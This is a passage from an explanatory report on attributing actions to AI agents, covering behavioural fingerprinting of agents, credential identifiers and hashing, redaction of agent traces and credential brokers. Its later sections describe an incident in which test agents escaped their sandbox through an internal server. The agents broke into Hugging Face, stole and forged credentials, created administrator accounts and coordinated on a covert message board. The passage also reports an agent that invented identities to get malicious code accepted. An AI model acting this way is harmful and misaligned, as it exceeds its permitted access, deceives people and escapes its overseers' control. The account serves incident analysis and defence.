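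A visitor that ignores planted instructions may be a simple script, but it may also be an agent. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which tries to identify the model behind an attack, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Attackers' agents can also learn to recognise decoys. In one experiment the paper cites, an attack agent correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and in 19% without the list.

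Ana's company would also have good reasons not to plant such instructions in its own storage console. Hidden text that redirects employees' agents is the kind of attack that makes premise 4 fail, and a badly worded test could cause another deletion.

### Which agent, and which model

Wang and colleagues' classifier could name the product, such as Comet. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the underlying model. They ran 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon tasks through the same harness, the software that turns a model's outputs into clicks and keystrokes, and recorded the actions with a script in each page. F1 scores ranged from 45% for the least recognisable model on one set of tasks to 96% for the most recognisable on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. Timing gave the strongest clues, such as how long a model waited before its first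 action and how much its pauses varied.

The result depended heavily on the harness. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Models missing from the training data were also hard to recognise as unknown. The classifier did worse than chance at flagging Seed-2.0-Lite as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks, even though this was the model it identified best after training on it. An investigator relying on such a classifier could therefore get a confident answer that names the wrong model. The study also used only sessions already known to be an agent's, so it can't help show that Ana wasn't at the keyboard.

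Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a danger to users. A malicious website that recognises the model could serve it instructions known to work on that model and show everyone else a normal page.

When code lacks a commit trailer naming the agent that wrote it, the agent's habits may still identify it. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests by five agents from the AIDev data, using 41 measurements such as the length of commit messages and the spread of changes across files. The classifier reached a weighted F1 of 97.2%, but that average favours common agents, and always answering "Codex" would have been right 65% of the time. Claude Code had only 458 pull requests. The classifier found 57% of them, and it was right in 82% of the cases where it answered "Claude Code". It most often mistook the ones it missed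 for Devin's work.

Ghaleb suggests that the method could expose agent-written code that people submit under their own names. The experiment doesn't test this, because every pull request in it came from an agent. If Ana submitted a change she wrote by hand, the classifier would have to attribute it to one of the five agents.

*AgenTag* (2026) reports similar accuracy, with an F1 of 0.96 when agents are weighted by frequency and 0.84 when they are weighted equally. It recommends less confidence in its classifications of rare agents, especially for repositories or periods unlike its training data. Some of the patterns it found come from the product's workflow rather than the model's coding style. GitHub Copilot, for instance, opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". That commit is easy to spot, but a squash merge can remove it and any trailer from the main branch's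 history.

### The argument from non-determinism

The success of the experiments above suggests that behaviour can serve as an identity signal for agents, at least in some cases. Otsuka and colleagues argue that it can't, because the same prompt can lead to quite different actions on successive runs.

They succeeded partly because much of what a website observes comes from ordinary program code around the model. Whatever the model writes, Skyvern's code enters all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with 10 milliseconds between keys. Habits can also be stable even when individual actions vary. Ana never types a sentence with exactly the same rhythm twice, but her average speed and the spread around it may change little from week to week.

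But Otsuka and colleagues were discussing authentication, which means deciding whether to let a particular caller in, and for that purpose they are right. Two copies of the cleanup agent have the same habits, so behaviour can't distinguish one run from another. A stranger can install the same product and produce the same pattern. From the pattern, an investigator can conclude at most that an agent like Ana's was probably active, and still needs other evidence that it was hers.

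### 190 people among 675 flagged sessions

Suppose that Ana's company forbids agents in its finance system and runs a detector on 10,000 browser sessions. Agents produced 5% of them. The detector catches 97% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 2% of people's sessions. The result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' sessions | 485 | 15 | 500 |
| People's sessions | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
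| Total | 675 | 9,325 | 10,000 |

Of the 675 flagged sessions, 190 belong to people, so if a manager sent a warning for each one, 28% of the warnings would be wrong. People's sessions outnumber agents' sessions by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among people's sessions produces many false alarms. If agents produced only 1% of sessions, the detector would flag 97 of theirs and 198 of people's, and two in three warnings would be wrong.

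A 2% error rate isn't pessimistic, even though the published detectors made almost no errors. The test in the study by Wang and colleagues would have included a fifth of the 546 human sessions, or about 109. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of human sessions could, with some luck, make no mistakes on a test that small.

The same arithmetic can make a flag much stronger evidence. If Ana has an agent installed and uses it in about half her sessions, a flag on one of those sessions is right about 98% of the time. An investigator should therefore find out whether she had an agent and how often she used it before giving the detector's result much weight.

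Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem. If Ana never used an agent but logged in 200 times a year, she would be flagged four times on average. If something about her typing or equipment sets off the detector, she might be flagged all 200 times for the same reason. A second detector that measures the same typing would probably make the same mistake. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a conversation record on her laptop from the time of the deletion.

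### Sessions that a person and an agent share

The table also relies on each session belonging entirely to a person or an agent. Ana may log in, ask her agent to find unused storage, take over to check one bucket and hand control back. Either label would be partly wrong for the whole session, and the investigator needs to know who made one particular click.

If the pointer didn't move before the delete button received a click, that is evidence that the deletion was automated, though Ana could also have reached the button with Tab and pressed Enter. Timing habits need much more activity to detect. In the experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the average score for naming the model was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An agent that took over for only the last few clicks might not leave enough events to identify it.

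Psychologists who run online studies have a similar problem when participants get some of their answers from a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording when participants switch to another window and comparing the number of keystrokes with the length of the final text. If a 400-character answer took six keystrokes, the participant almost certainly didn't type it there. But the keystroke count doesn't show who composed the answer, since people also paste from their own notes.

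### Assistive technology

Some people use computers in ways the detectors associate with agents. A screen reader lets a blind person activate a button without moving a pointer, dictation software enters a whole phrase at once, and voice control can click a link by name. The comparison groups in the experiments were 56 undergraduates and people solving visual CAPTCHAs, and the CAPTCHA group is very unlikely to have included blind users. The low error rates for people may not apply to those who use these tools.

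Suppose that 1% of people's sessions in the invented company, or 95, involve assistive software that the detector always flags. Those sessions would make up half of the 190 false alarms. Since the same employees would be flagged every time they logged in, they would also be the most likely to be accused because of repeated flags.

Better detectors may not solve this. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Anthropic's computer-use feature can control a Mac through the Accessibility API, which Apple created for assistive software. If an agent and a voice-control program both send clicks through that API, a website may receive much the same events from each. A detector that learned to flag the agent could therefore flag disabled users too. A company can reduce the harm by asking the employee what software they use before drawing any conclusion, and by never accusing anyone on the basis of a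 flag alone.

### Detectors that go out of date

Several of the best clues depend on details that a developer could change quickly. For example, Skyvern's 10-millisecond gap between keys is set in its code. Wang and colleagues found that Claude filled in fields without keystrokes by default, while *Whose Agent Are You* recorded roughly 40 to 70 key presses for Claude in one scenario. Different tasks or versions may explain the discrepancy, and either would be a problem for a detector trained on only one study's data. Newer models have also begun to vary their mouse movements.

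When Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to disguise agents by inserting random delays between their actions, the classifier became much less accurate, but it largely recovered after they retrained it on delayed sessions. Telling the models to follow a fixed browsing procedure had a similar effect. On one shopping task, the score fell from 0.917 to 0.443, then rose to 0.955 after retraining. Operators can therefore keep a detector accurate if they have labelled sessions showing the new behaviour, but a detector that isn't updated may become less accurate. Ghaleb didn't test how the coding agents' habits change over time, and suggests doing so by training on older pull requests and testing on newer ones.

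Signed web requests avoid this problem where agents use them. If Ana's company wants to use a detector's result months later, it should record the detector's version and tested error rates at the time of the deletion. It should also keep the measurements behind the result so that others can check them. For typing, these can be mostly the intervals between keystrokes, because a recording of the keys themselves would include her passwords.

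## Credential and identifier: logging who acted without storing secrets

To test premise 2, that only one person holds the account, an investigator has to know which credential the caller presented and who else had a copy. The account name often doesn't identify the credential. Suppose the build tools' service account has three keys: one in the deployment program, one on a test machine, and one pasted into the cleanup agent's settings. The storage log shows build-tools@example.com whichever key the caller used.

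If the log stored the key sent with each request, an investigator could see which key deleted the bucket. But anyone who could read the log could then use the keys, and logs are often available to analysts, backup systems and outside monitoring firms. A suspicious deletion could have come from anyone with that access. Removing the keys makes the log safer to share, but the investigator can't tell which key was used.

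Most systems deal with this by logging a credential identifier, a value that points to one credential but that nobody can use to log in. The entry for the deletion could then contain "key 3", and the company's records would show that key 3 was the one in the agent's settings.

### Kinds of credential identifier

| Identifier | Where it comes from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public key ID | the issuer assigns it along with the secret | with each new key |
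| Token serial number ("jti") | the issuer writes it into the token | with each new token |
| Key thumbprint | a hash of the caller's public key | with each new key pair |
| Plain hash | anyone who has the credential can compute it | with each new credential |
| Keyed hash | only someone with the hashing key can compute it | with each new credential or new hashing key |

The first three need no secret. An AWS access key ID, for example, belongs to a secret key that the caller signs requests with but doesn't send, so AWS can log the ID openly. Knowing a token's serial number doesn't help a thief either, because the thief can't produce the issuer's signature.

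A thumbprint identifies a key pair, and a serial number identifies a single token. If the cleanup agent gets a new token every five minutes through the night but keeps the same key pair, the thumbprint links all of the night's requests, and the serial number identifies the token used to delete the bucket at 3:10.

Many tokens are random strings with no public part, so a logging system has to derive an identifier from the secret. Some products show the last four characters. With 62 letters and digits there are about 14.8 million possible endings, and a company with 5,000 tokens is more likely than not to have two with the same ending. A hash of the whole token avoids such collisions.

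### Hashing a token and hashing a PIN

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the text from the value. An attacker can still guess the text, hash each guess and look for a match. With N possible texts and r guesses per second, trying them all takes N/r seconds.

Suppose an attacker can compute a billion hashes per second, which is within reach of one graphics card:

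| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| eight-digit number | 10⁸, or 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 random letters and digits | 62³⁰, or about 6 × 10⁵³ | about 2 × 10³⁷ years |

A plain hash therefore protects a long random token but not a PIN, customer number or date of birth. Passwords that people choose are often vulnerable too, since attackers start with lists of common ones.

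A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. The usual method, HMAC, computes

```
HMAC(k, m) = H( (k ⊕ opad) || H( (k ⊕ ipad) || m ) )
```

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, k is the key (padded to a fixed length), m is the text, "opad" and "ipad" are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit and || joins them end to end. Without k, an attacker who has copied the log can't test any guess, even for an eight-digit number. Anyone who has k, or can ask a server that has it, can still test guesses.

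Replacing the hashing key also makes it harder to trace a token through the log. If the company replaces the key on 1 November, a token that the agent used on 30 October and again on 2 November will appear in the log as two unrelated hashes. An investigator who later finds the token in a leaked file and hashes it with the new key will find only the second use. The company can keep the old key under tight access, solely for checking old hashes. It might instead destroy the key so that no one can check old hashes of PINs again.

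### How four systems log credentials

HashiCorp's Vault is a program in which companies store secrets. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault's audit log contains nearly every request and response, with most of the text hashed using HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash. To find out what a known token did, an investigator can submit it to a Vault endpoint that returns its hash and then search the log file for that hash, as HashiCorp's *How to Determine Hashed Values in Audit Logs* shows. The endpoint is not on HashiCorp's short list of unaudited paths, so using it to try 100 million PINs would leave a very conspicuous trail in the log.

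Vault hashes only text. If a program sends a PIN as a number, the PIN appears in the log unhashed, so HashiCorp recommends putting sensitive numbers in quotation marks. If an administrator chooses to log request headers, Vault also leaves those unhashed by default. If somebody disables an audit device, the component that writes the log, nobody can compute matching hashes for its old entries. Re-enabling it in the same place doesn't help, because Vault creates a new hashing key, which it calls a salt.

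Vault's service tokens also have an accessor, a separate value that lets an administrator look up or revoke a token without knowing the token itself. Batch tokens, Vault's other main kind, have no accessor. Vault hashes accessors in the log by default too, but a company can turn this off to make the log easier to search.

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, uses serial numbers. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* describes how its server puts a random identifier in each token it issues to a service account, and logs the identifier both at issue and at each use. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* shows the form that the field takes in the log:

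```
"authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id": "JTI=JWT_ID"
```

An administrator who notices a strange request can then trace it in three steps:

1. Copy the credential identifier from the strange request.
2. Search for the entry in which the server issued a token with that identifier, and read who asked for it.
3. If the requester also used a token, repeat the search with that token's identifier.

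The trace can lead through several programs. It often reaches a machine rather than a person, because the Kubernetes software on each machine requests tokens for the containers there. The feature became generally available in Kubernetes 1.32. Its designers deliberately left the requester's identity out of the token, so the trace fails if the company has deleted the entry from step 2.

Some programs log in to Kubernetes with a certificate instead. Ahmed (2024), in *Standardizing credential IDs for X.509 client certificates*, reported that there was no clear standard way to identify these certificates, and that contributors had settled on the SHA-256 hash of the whole certificate. The hash identifies the certificate exactly, but it changes when the certificate is renewed, even if the program keeps the same key.

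GitHub uses a plain hash, which is reasonable because it generates long random tokens itself. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced that audit logs could contain hashed tokens and keys for Git activity. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* gives a one-line command for hashing a token, and an investigator can search the log for the result to find every event under that token. Anyone who has the token gets the same hash, so two companies can match their logs without sharing a key. However, GitHub provides this information only for actions outside its website, so an agent that edits a file in Ana's logged-in browser leaves no token hash.

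Microsoft Entra puts two identifiers in the tokens it issues. All tokens derived from one interactive login share a session identifier, and each token also has its own unique token identifier. Both identifiers appear in the sign-in logs and in the logs for Exchange email, SharePoint files, Teams and Microsoft Graph, but the field names differ. In the Graph log, the token identifier is called "SignInActivityId". Some Exchange entries lack the identifiers, including certain entries that combine several events and those from background processes.

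If the cleanup agent uses the login that Ana left on her laptop, its requests and hers share a session identifier. Their token identifiers may differ, but an auditor can use them to tell the two apart only if somebody recorded which program received which token.

### Secrets in an agent's own records

The records that could best settle premise 4 are also the most likely to contain secrets. An agent's trace is its operator's step-by-step record of a run, and it may include Ana's prompt, the arguments the agent sent to each tool, and everything the tools returned. The service can replace a token with an identifier in its log because the token is in a known field, but in a trace, a password can appear anywhere in a sentence or program output.

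*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) examined 230,935 sessions of a security-testing agent. In the most common kind of leak, the user pasted a whole settings file into the prompt, with a remark such as "here's my env, continue from the failed run". In 1,758 sessions (0.76%), users pasted identifiers of live systems, such as internal host names and storage bucket names. These identifiers aren't secrets in the way credentials are, but they would show an attacker where to look.

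Tool output is harder to control because the user may never see it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a key that entered a transcript when an agent listed the programs running on a machine, one of which had the key in its command line. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. They found 1,708 security issues in 520 of the 17,022 skills they sampled. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the issues, because agent software passes whatever a program prints to the model. If a programmer added a line that prints a password during testing, that line therefore also puts the password in the trace.

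In *AgentLeak* (2026), agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and sensitive data appeared in system logs even more often. The text shown to users almost always contained none, so a company that reviewed only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of these leaks. The test covered private data generally, so the rates for passwords and keys may differ.

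OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, reduces the risk of logging secrets partly through its defaults. Its conventions for AI systems, which are still developing, have treated prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results as content that is recorded only if the operator turns it on, while model and tool names are ordinary fields. Under the conventions, programs should also remove usernames and passwords from any web address they log. With the default settings, the trace of Ana's cleanup might therefore show that the agent called "delete bucket" at 14:02, but not the bucket's name or her request. An operator who turns on content recording gets those details but then has to find any secrets in them.

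### What redaction misses, and what it destroys

Operators usually look for secrets with a scanner that searches text for patterns such as the prefix of an AWS key. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that records agents' runs and redacts them before writing the final record. Its scanner's documented gaps include passwords, JWTs, connection strings and the bearer tokens that most agents use to log in. The software scans the redacted text again, but a second scan with the same patterns will miss the same secrets.

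An earlier evaluation of the software, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), tried to measure how well its redaction works. The researchers planted a token in ten runs, and the scanner missed it every time because its patterns didn't cover the token's format. They withdrew a previous claim of perfect recall (the share of secrets found) because the test behind it had never exercised redaction. They attribute the misses to the test token, not the redaction mechanism, and report that the scanner correctly handled the three of its 14 supported key formats that they tested separately.

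Scanners with more varied patterns find more secrets but still miss many. *SecretSifter* (2026) compares scanners on web traffic containing 198 secrets. Its own tool had the best balance of recall and precision, with 24 false alarms. Judging by its published scores, it found about 158 secrets and missed about 40. Three other scanners found between 20% and 32%. The comparison favours SecretSifter because only its decryptor could handle the encryption used on 37 of the secrets. The results may also not carry over to agent traces.

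*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) gives a reason to distrust any single measure of a scanner's performance. One scanner had the worst precision on examples the researchers constructed but the fewest findings per line on 292,527 lines of real code. All ten findings in the real code were false alarms, such as a sample web address containing the word "password". Another scanner, TruffleHog, found far fewer secrets when the surrounding text didn't help identify them. This matters for traces, which often contain a key without the label that would accompany it in a settings file.

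Redaction can also remove the evidence an investigator needs. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) tested this with 240 scripted agent runs, 210 of which contained a planted fault. In 60 of the faulty runs, the agent used the wrong customer's data or mixed customers' data together. A diagnostic program found all 60 in the raw traces but none after pattern-based redaction, which had removed the names that revealed these errors. Over all 210 faults, the program succeeded on 140 with redacted traces and on all 210 when the researchers instead replaced each name with a consistent pseudonym. Even after redaction, an attacker using a careful matching method could still single out 225 of the 240 runs.

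A pseudonym of this kind works like a credential identifier. When a scanner finds a token in Ana's trace, it could replace the token with its hash instead of the word "REDACTED". If the token was for GitHub, its plain SHA-256 hash would match the entry in GitHub's audit log, and the investigator could connect the conversation to the action without comparing times. For short secrets, the operator should use a keyed hash. This doesn't help with secrets the scanner misses.

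### Credential brokers

A credential broker reduces the need for redaction by keeping the long-lived secret from the agent. The broker stores the secret and checks who is asking. It may then give the agent a temporary token, or make the request itself and return only the result.

AWS's IAM Credential Broker, in public preview since 29 November 2026, mostly takes the first approach. ITmedia reports that the original credential stays inside the broker, and that with OAuth the agent's code receives only a short-lived access token. The broker also supplies API keys, which are fixed passwords that outside services issue for programs. The short lifetime is guaranteed only for OAuth, so an API key that an agent collects may still work a month later.

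*1Password Credential Broker reduces secret sprawl through identity-based credential delivery* (Help Net Security, June 2026) covers a broker that started as a private beta for automated jobs on GitHub. The broker checks which job is requesting a credential before releasing it, and logs requests and deliveries. A delivery record shows that the job received the credential, but what the job did with it appears only in the log of the service where it was used.

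*aiAuthZ* (2026) takes the second approach. The agent writes a placeholder where the key would go, and a gateway inserts the real key after it has authorized the request. The key never enters the agent's prompt or its trace. *CapSeal* (2026) has the agent submit a request to a broker on the same machine, which carries it out and keeps an audit trail. This approach protects the secret best, but the outside service then receives requests only from the gateway or broker. If every agent in the company goes through one gateway with one key, the service's log looks much like the build tools' entry in the first section.

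Attribution then depends on the broker's log, and on whether an investigator can match it to the service's log. Chinmina, a broker that issues GitHub tokens, has a simple solution. Its log contains the SHA-256 hash of each token it issues, and Chinmina recommends using this to find GitHub's entries for the same token. For Ana's agent, the two logs might look like this:

| Log | Time | Identity | Event | Token hash |
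|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | 14:01:58 | run-7f3a, for ana@example.com | issued a token | EH4L8o6P... |
| GitHub | 14:02:11 | the broker's GitHub app | changed the bucket list | EH4L8o6P... |

Together, the two rows show that the credential GitHub accepted was the one the broker gave to run-7f3a for Ana, which neither row shows alone. If the broker had reused one token for ten agents, the hash would match all ten agents. A gateway that makes the requests itself can't separate them by token, so it should record any identifier that the outside service returns for each request.

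Under this arrangement, premise 1 depends largely on the broker. If the broker loses its log or an attacker controls it, every request through it may have no known author. Vault is unusually strict in that, once a company has enabled auditing, it refuses to complete a request that no audit device can record. A broker with the same rule would sometimes stop agents from working, but it wouldn't hand out credentials without a record. Companies also have to keep agents from bypassing the broker. *aiAuthZ* suggests checking whether the agent still has its own tools for running commands or reading web pages, and cutting off every network route except the gateway.

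### A stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the key in the cleanup agent's settings and deletes the billing bucket from another machine. The log contains the right account and credential identifier, and the investigator correctly traces the key to Ana's agent, but neither Ana nor the agent deleted the bucket. An identifier shows which credential the caller presented, so it can't distinguish the owner from a thief with a copy.

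Such thefts are plausible enough that an investigator should consider them early. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the security firm GitGuardian's count of 23.8 million secrets newly exposed in public GitHub commits during 2024. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites 28.65 million for 2025, including 24,008 in configuration files for MCP tool servers, of which 2,117 were valid. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth.

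Agents also leak secrets. *CredLeakBench* (2026) found that all seven models it tested sometimes handed credentials to illegitimate destinations, even when nobody had asked them to log in anywhere. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents, though some may have been placeholders.

Exposed keys can remain usable for years. Truffle Security, which sells a secret scanner, verified 64,024 leaked AWS keys and found 88% still active, according to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials*. The median key had been active for five years. AWS had already flagged 929 of the keys as compromised, and all 929 still worked. If the cleanup agent's key was one of these, any log entry under it from the last five years could record a stranger's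 action.

The identifier still helps, because it lets the investigator find everything that anyone did with the key. If the agent always worked from 192.0.2.17 and a second address appears on the day of the deletion, the investigator can separate the requests by address. Microsoft recommends a similar approach for a phished token, which is to revoke the user's sessions, find the session identifier in the sign-in log, and search the other logs for it. In its example, the attacker added people to a Teams channel, posted a phishing message and deleted files, all under the victim's name. In a real case that Microsoft describes, the attacker used the stolen credentials to start a new session, so the session identifier distinguished the attacker's requests from the user's. If a thief copies a token from an existing session, the session identifier is the same, and the investigator has to separate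 the requests by address, device and time.

Short-lived tokens give a thief less time. If the broker issued the token at 13:55 and it expired at 14:10, the investigator only has to consider who could have copied it in those fifteen minutes. Short-lived tokens can still be stolen, though. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes a flaw in AWS's AgentCore that let an attacker obtain an agent's temporary credentials with a single prompt and reach other agents in the same account. Requests made with those credentials would have appeared under the agent's own role.

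Binding a token to a private key is a stronger defence. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker ties each token to the identity of one running program, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. The broker also records the chain of delegation in a tamper-evident log. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keys that can't leave the hardware. A log entry made with such a credential is good evidence that the request came from that program or machine. However, an attacker who has taken over the agent can still have it sign requests without changing the credential or its identifier.

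## Account and operator: finding out whose agent it was

So far, the people investigating the deleted bucket have worked for the company that ran the agent, so they could search Ana's laptop, the login server and the credential broker. If another organisation's agent deletes the bucket, the investigators have only their own company's logs, and the account in those logs may belong to somebody who has never heard of the agent.

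The operator is the organisation or person that runs an agent. It may be a different party from the account holder in the log, the cloud provider whose address the requests came from, and the developer of the model. The affected company can often use the activity patterns described earlier to show from its own logs that an agent was at work. To identify the operator, the company needs something that connects its log to that operator, and to identify the specific run, it almost always needs the operator's records.

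### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents broke into its production systems over a weekend, read private data and copied credentials. OpenAI was running the agents to test two models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through a given flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal server from which they could install software, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test.

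Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent framework but names no operator. The framework appeared to have been built for security research. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from many short-lived sandboxes, but didn't know which model was behind the framework. The company suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Neither guess was right, since most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had never released.

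Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform logs. Some of the actions were submissions to an evaluation, which strongly suggested that somebody was testing a model, but many laboratories and universities run such tests.

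### Other people's names

The agents often used genuine credentials, so the systems they entered would have logged genuine accounts. OpenAI's technical report describes these, among others:

| Credential | Where the agents got it | Whose name a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | a public dataset | the users who had leaked them |
| a login for "Organization 1", an unnamed storage service | a public archive of pasted text | one customer of that service |
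| temporary credentials of a Hugging Face server | the server itself, after the break-in | Hugging Face's own machine |
| a key for Hugging Face's private network | its stored secrets | a newly enrolled company device |
| a token forged with Hugging Face's signing key | the agents made it | any account the forger chose |
| a shared Artifactory login, until early July | OpenAI supplied it | any of OpenAI's research programs |

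Premise 2, that one person alone holds the account, is false for the shared login. It may be true for the 14 users, who probably each had their own account, but premise 3 fails because they had published the means to use it. The forged token casts doubt on premise 1, because the log entry would correctly report a valid signature on a token that Hugging Face never issued. A system that logs a serial number for every token it issues, as Kubernetes does, could expose such a forgery because no issuance record would match the token, unless the forger copied a real serial number.

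Source addresses didn't identify the operator either. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a container that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. Modal could have identified the customer, but the agents had broken into the container too, so the customer was not their operator. In another case, an agent got a public screenshot service to open a page that requested data from Hugging Face, then read the reply in the screenshot. Hugging Face would have seen a request from the screenshot service.

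Labels could mislead too. The program in the rented container was called CyberGym, the name of a published security test. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July saying that an unknown third party had set up and named the program. Two weeks after the disclosure, investigators knew who had attacked Hugging Face but not who had operated the machine the attack came from.

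Some of these entries were older than the attack. On 26 May, agents in a separate OpenAI research run used six leaked Hugging Face tokens and created repositories under other people's accounts. OpenAI has found no connection with the July intrusion. Anybody reading Hugging Face's records in June would have found a user creating a private dataset, which is routine activity on the site. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* adds that the agents affected four accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access. The holders of those accounts were in the position Ana would be in if her manager read only the storage log.

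### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its data. It did not know that its own agents were responsible. (Willison dates the contact to 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.)

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual identity-related requests involving Artifactory. By then the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own systems. During the cleanup, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face also told them that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

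OpenAI's report says only that the matching credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. That caution is reasonable, because if the two credentials were among the leaked user tokens, a second thief could have found them too. Secrets from inside Hugging Face would have been much stronger evidence. The server name and the storage account made the case strong, because OpenAI had Hugging Face's secrets, Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's internal server, and neither company could easily have produced the other's evidence by mistake.

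Linking the agents to OpenAI took four days from the disclosure and nine from their first command on a Hugging Face server. It might have taken longer if the agents had stopped on 13 July, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation concerned its own systems. OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when its responders traced suspicious network scans to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff member advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

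Hugging Face's notice of 16 July didn't include the server name or the storage account. Publishing them might have let OpenAI recognise the agents as its own on the 17th, but it could also have cast suspicion on companies whose systems the agents had only passed through. Companies could reduce that risk by exchanging hashes of stolen tokens instead.

### Eighty-four days and one hour

An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes a much slower case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare scheme, did not receive notice until 10 September, 84 days later.

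After this delay, if the portal kept its access logs for 90 days, as CloudTrail does with its event history, its staff would have had six days to save the relevant entries. The phrase "an OpenAI agent" also identifies the model's developer more clearly than the operator, because it could mean an agent run by OpenAI or by a customer using OpenAI's software. A public portal's log would probably not settle this, since it typically records visitors by IP address.

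The same article describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a human maintainer to accept it. Here one party was behind several apparent people, whereas Premise 2 concerns accounts that several parties share. A maintainer who saw two contributors supporting a change would reasonably count two opinions. AISI was the operator, and its monitoring detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Its staff contained the incident within an hour.

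OpenAI's agents also created accounts inside the company's own systems. On 26 June they created an administrator account on Artifactory called "karchive7dee-admin", which a hurried reader could mistake for an employee's. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, and on 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created on the new version.

### From the company to the run

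Once OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own, it was possible to investigate which of them did what. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, which OpenAI had not intended as a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

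The agents posted under names they made up, often based on their assigned tasks. PHASEONE10841 started the board, and a later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. Since the names were only text, any agent could presumably have signed a message with another's name.

METR had better evidence in the transcripts, which are OpenAI's records of what each run did, including the model's written reasoning. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript step that wrote each one. From this sample, it estimated that the roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR had records of only a little over 90% of that activity. The transcripts let METR attribute particular steps to particular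 runs. For example, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials, and JAN183411 was the first to execute commands on Hugging Face's servers.

METR also estimated that about 95% of the attacking agents used the unreleased research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Hugging Face could not have worked this out from its logs. Even with the transcripts, matching a run to an entry in Hugging Face's logs would have been awkward, because the individual steps in the transcripts had no timestamps. METR had to estimate the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

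### Relying on the operator's own record

OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence about its own agents. It chose to investigate 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first improvised messages in May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also ran the searches that selected the transcripts. The first search, for signs of the intrusion, produced about 285. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search that produced 1,196, including some from the first set. METR then revised its findings substantially, so OpenAI's choice of records had affected the conclusions even though it was cooperating.

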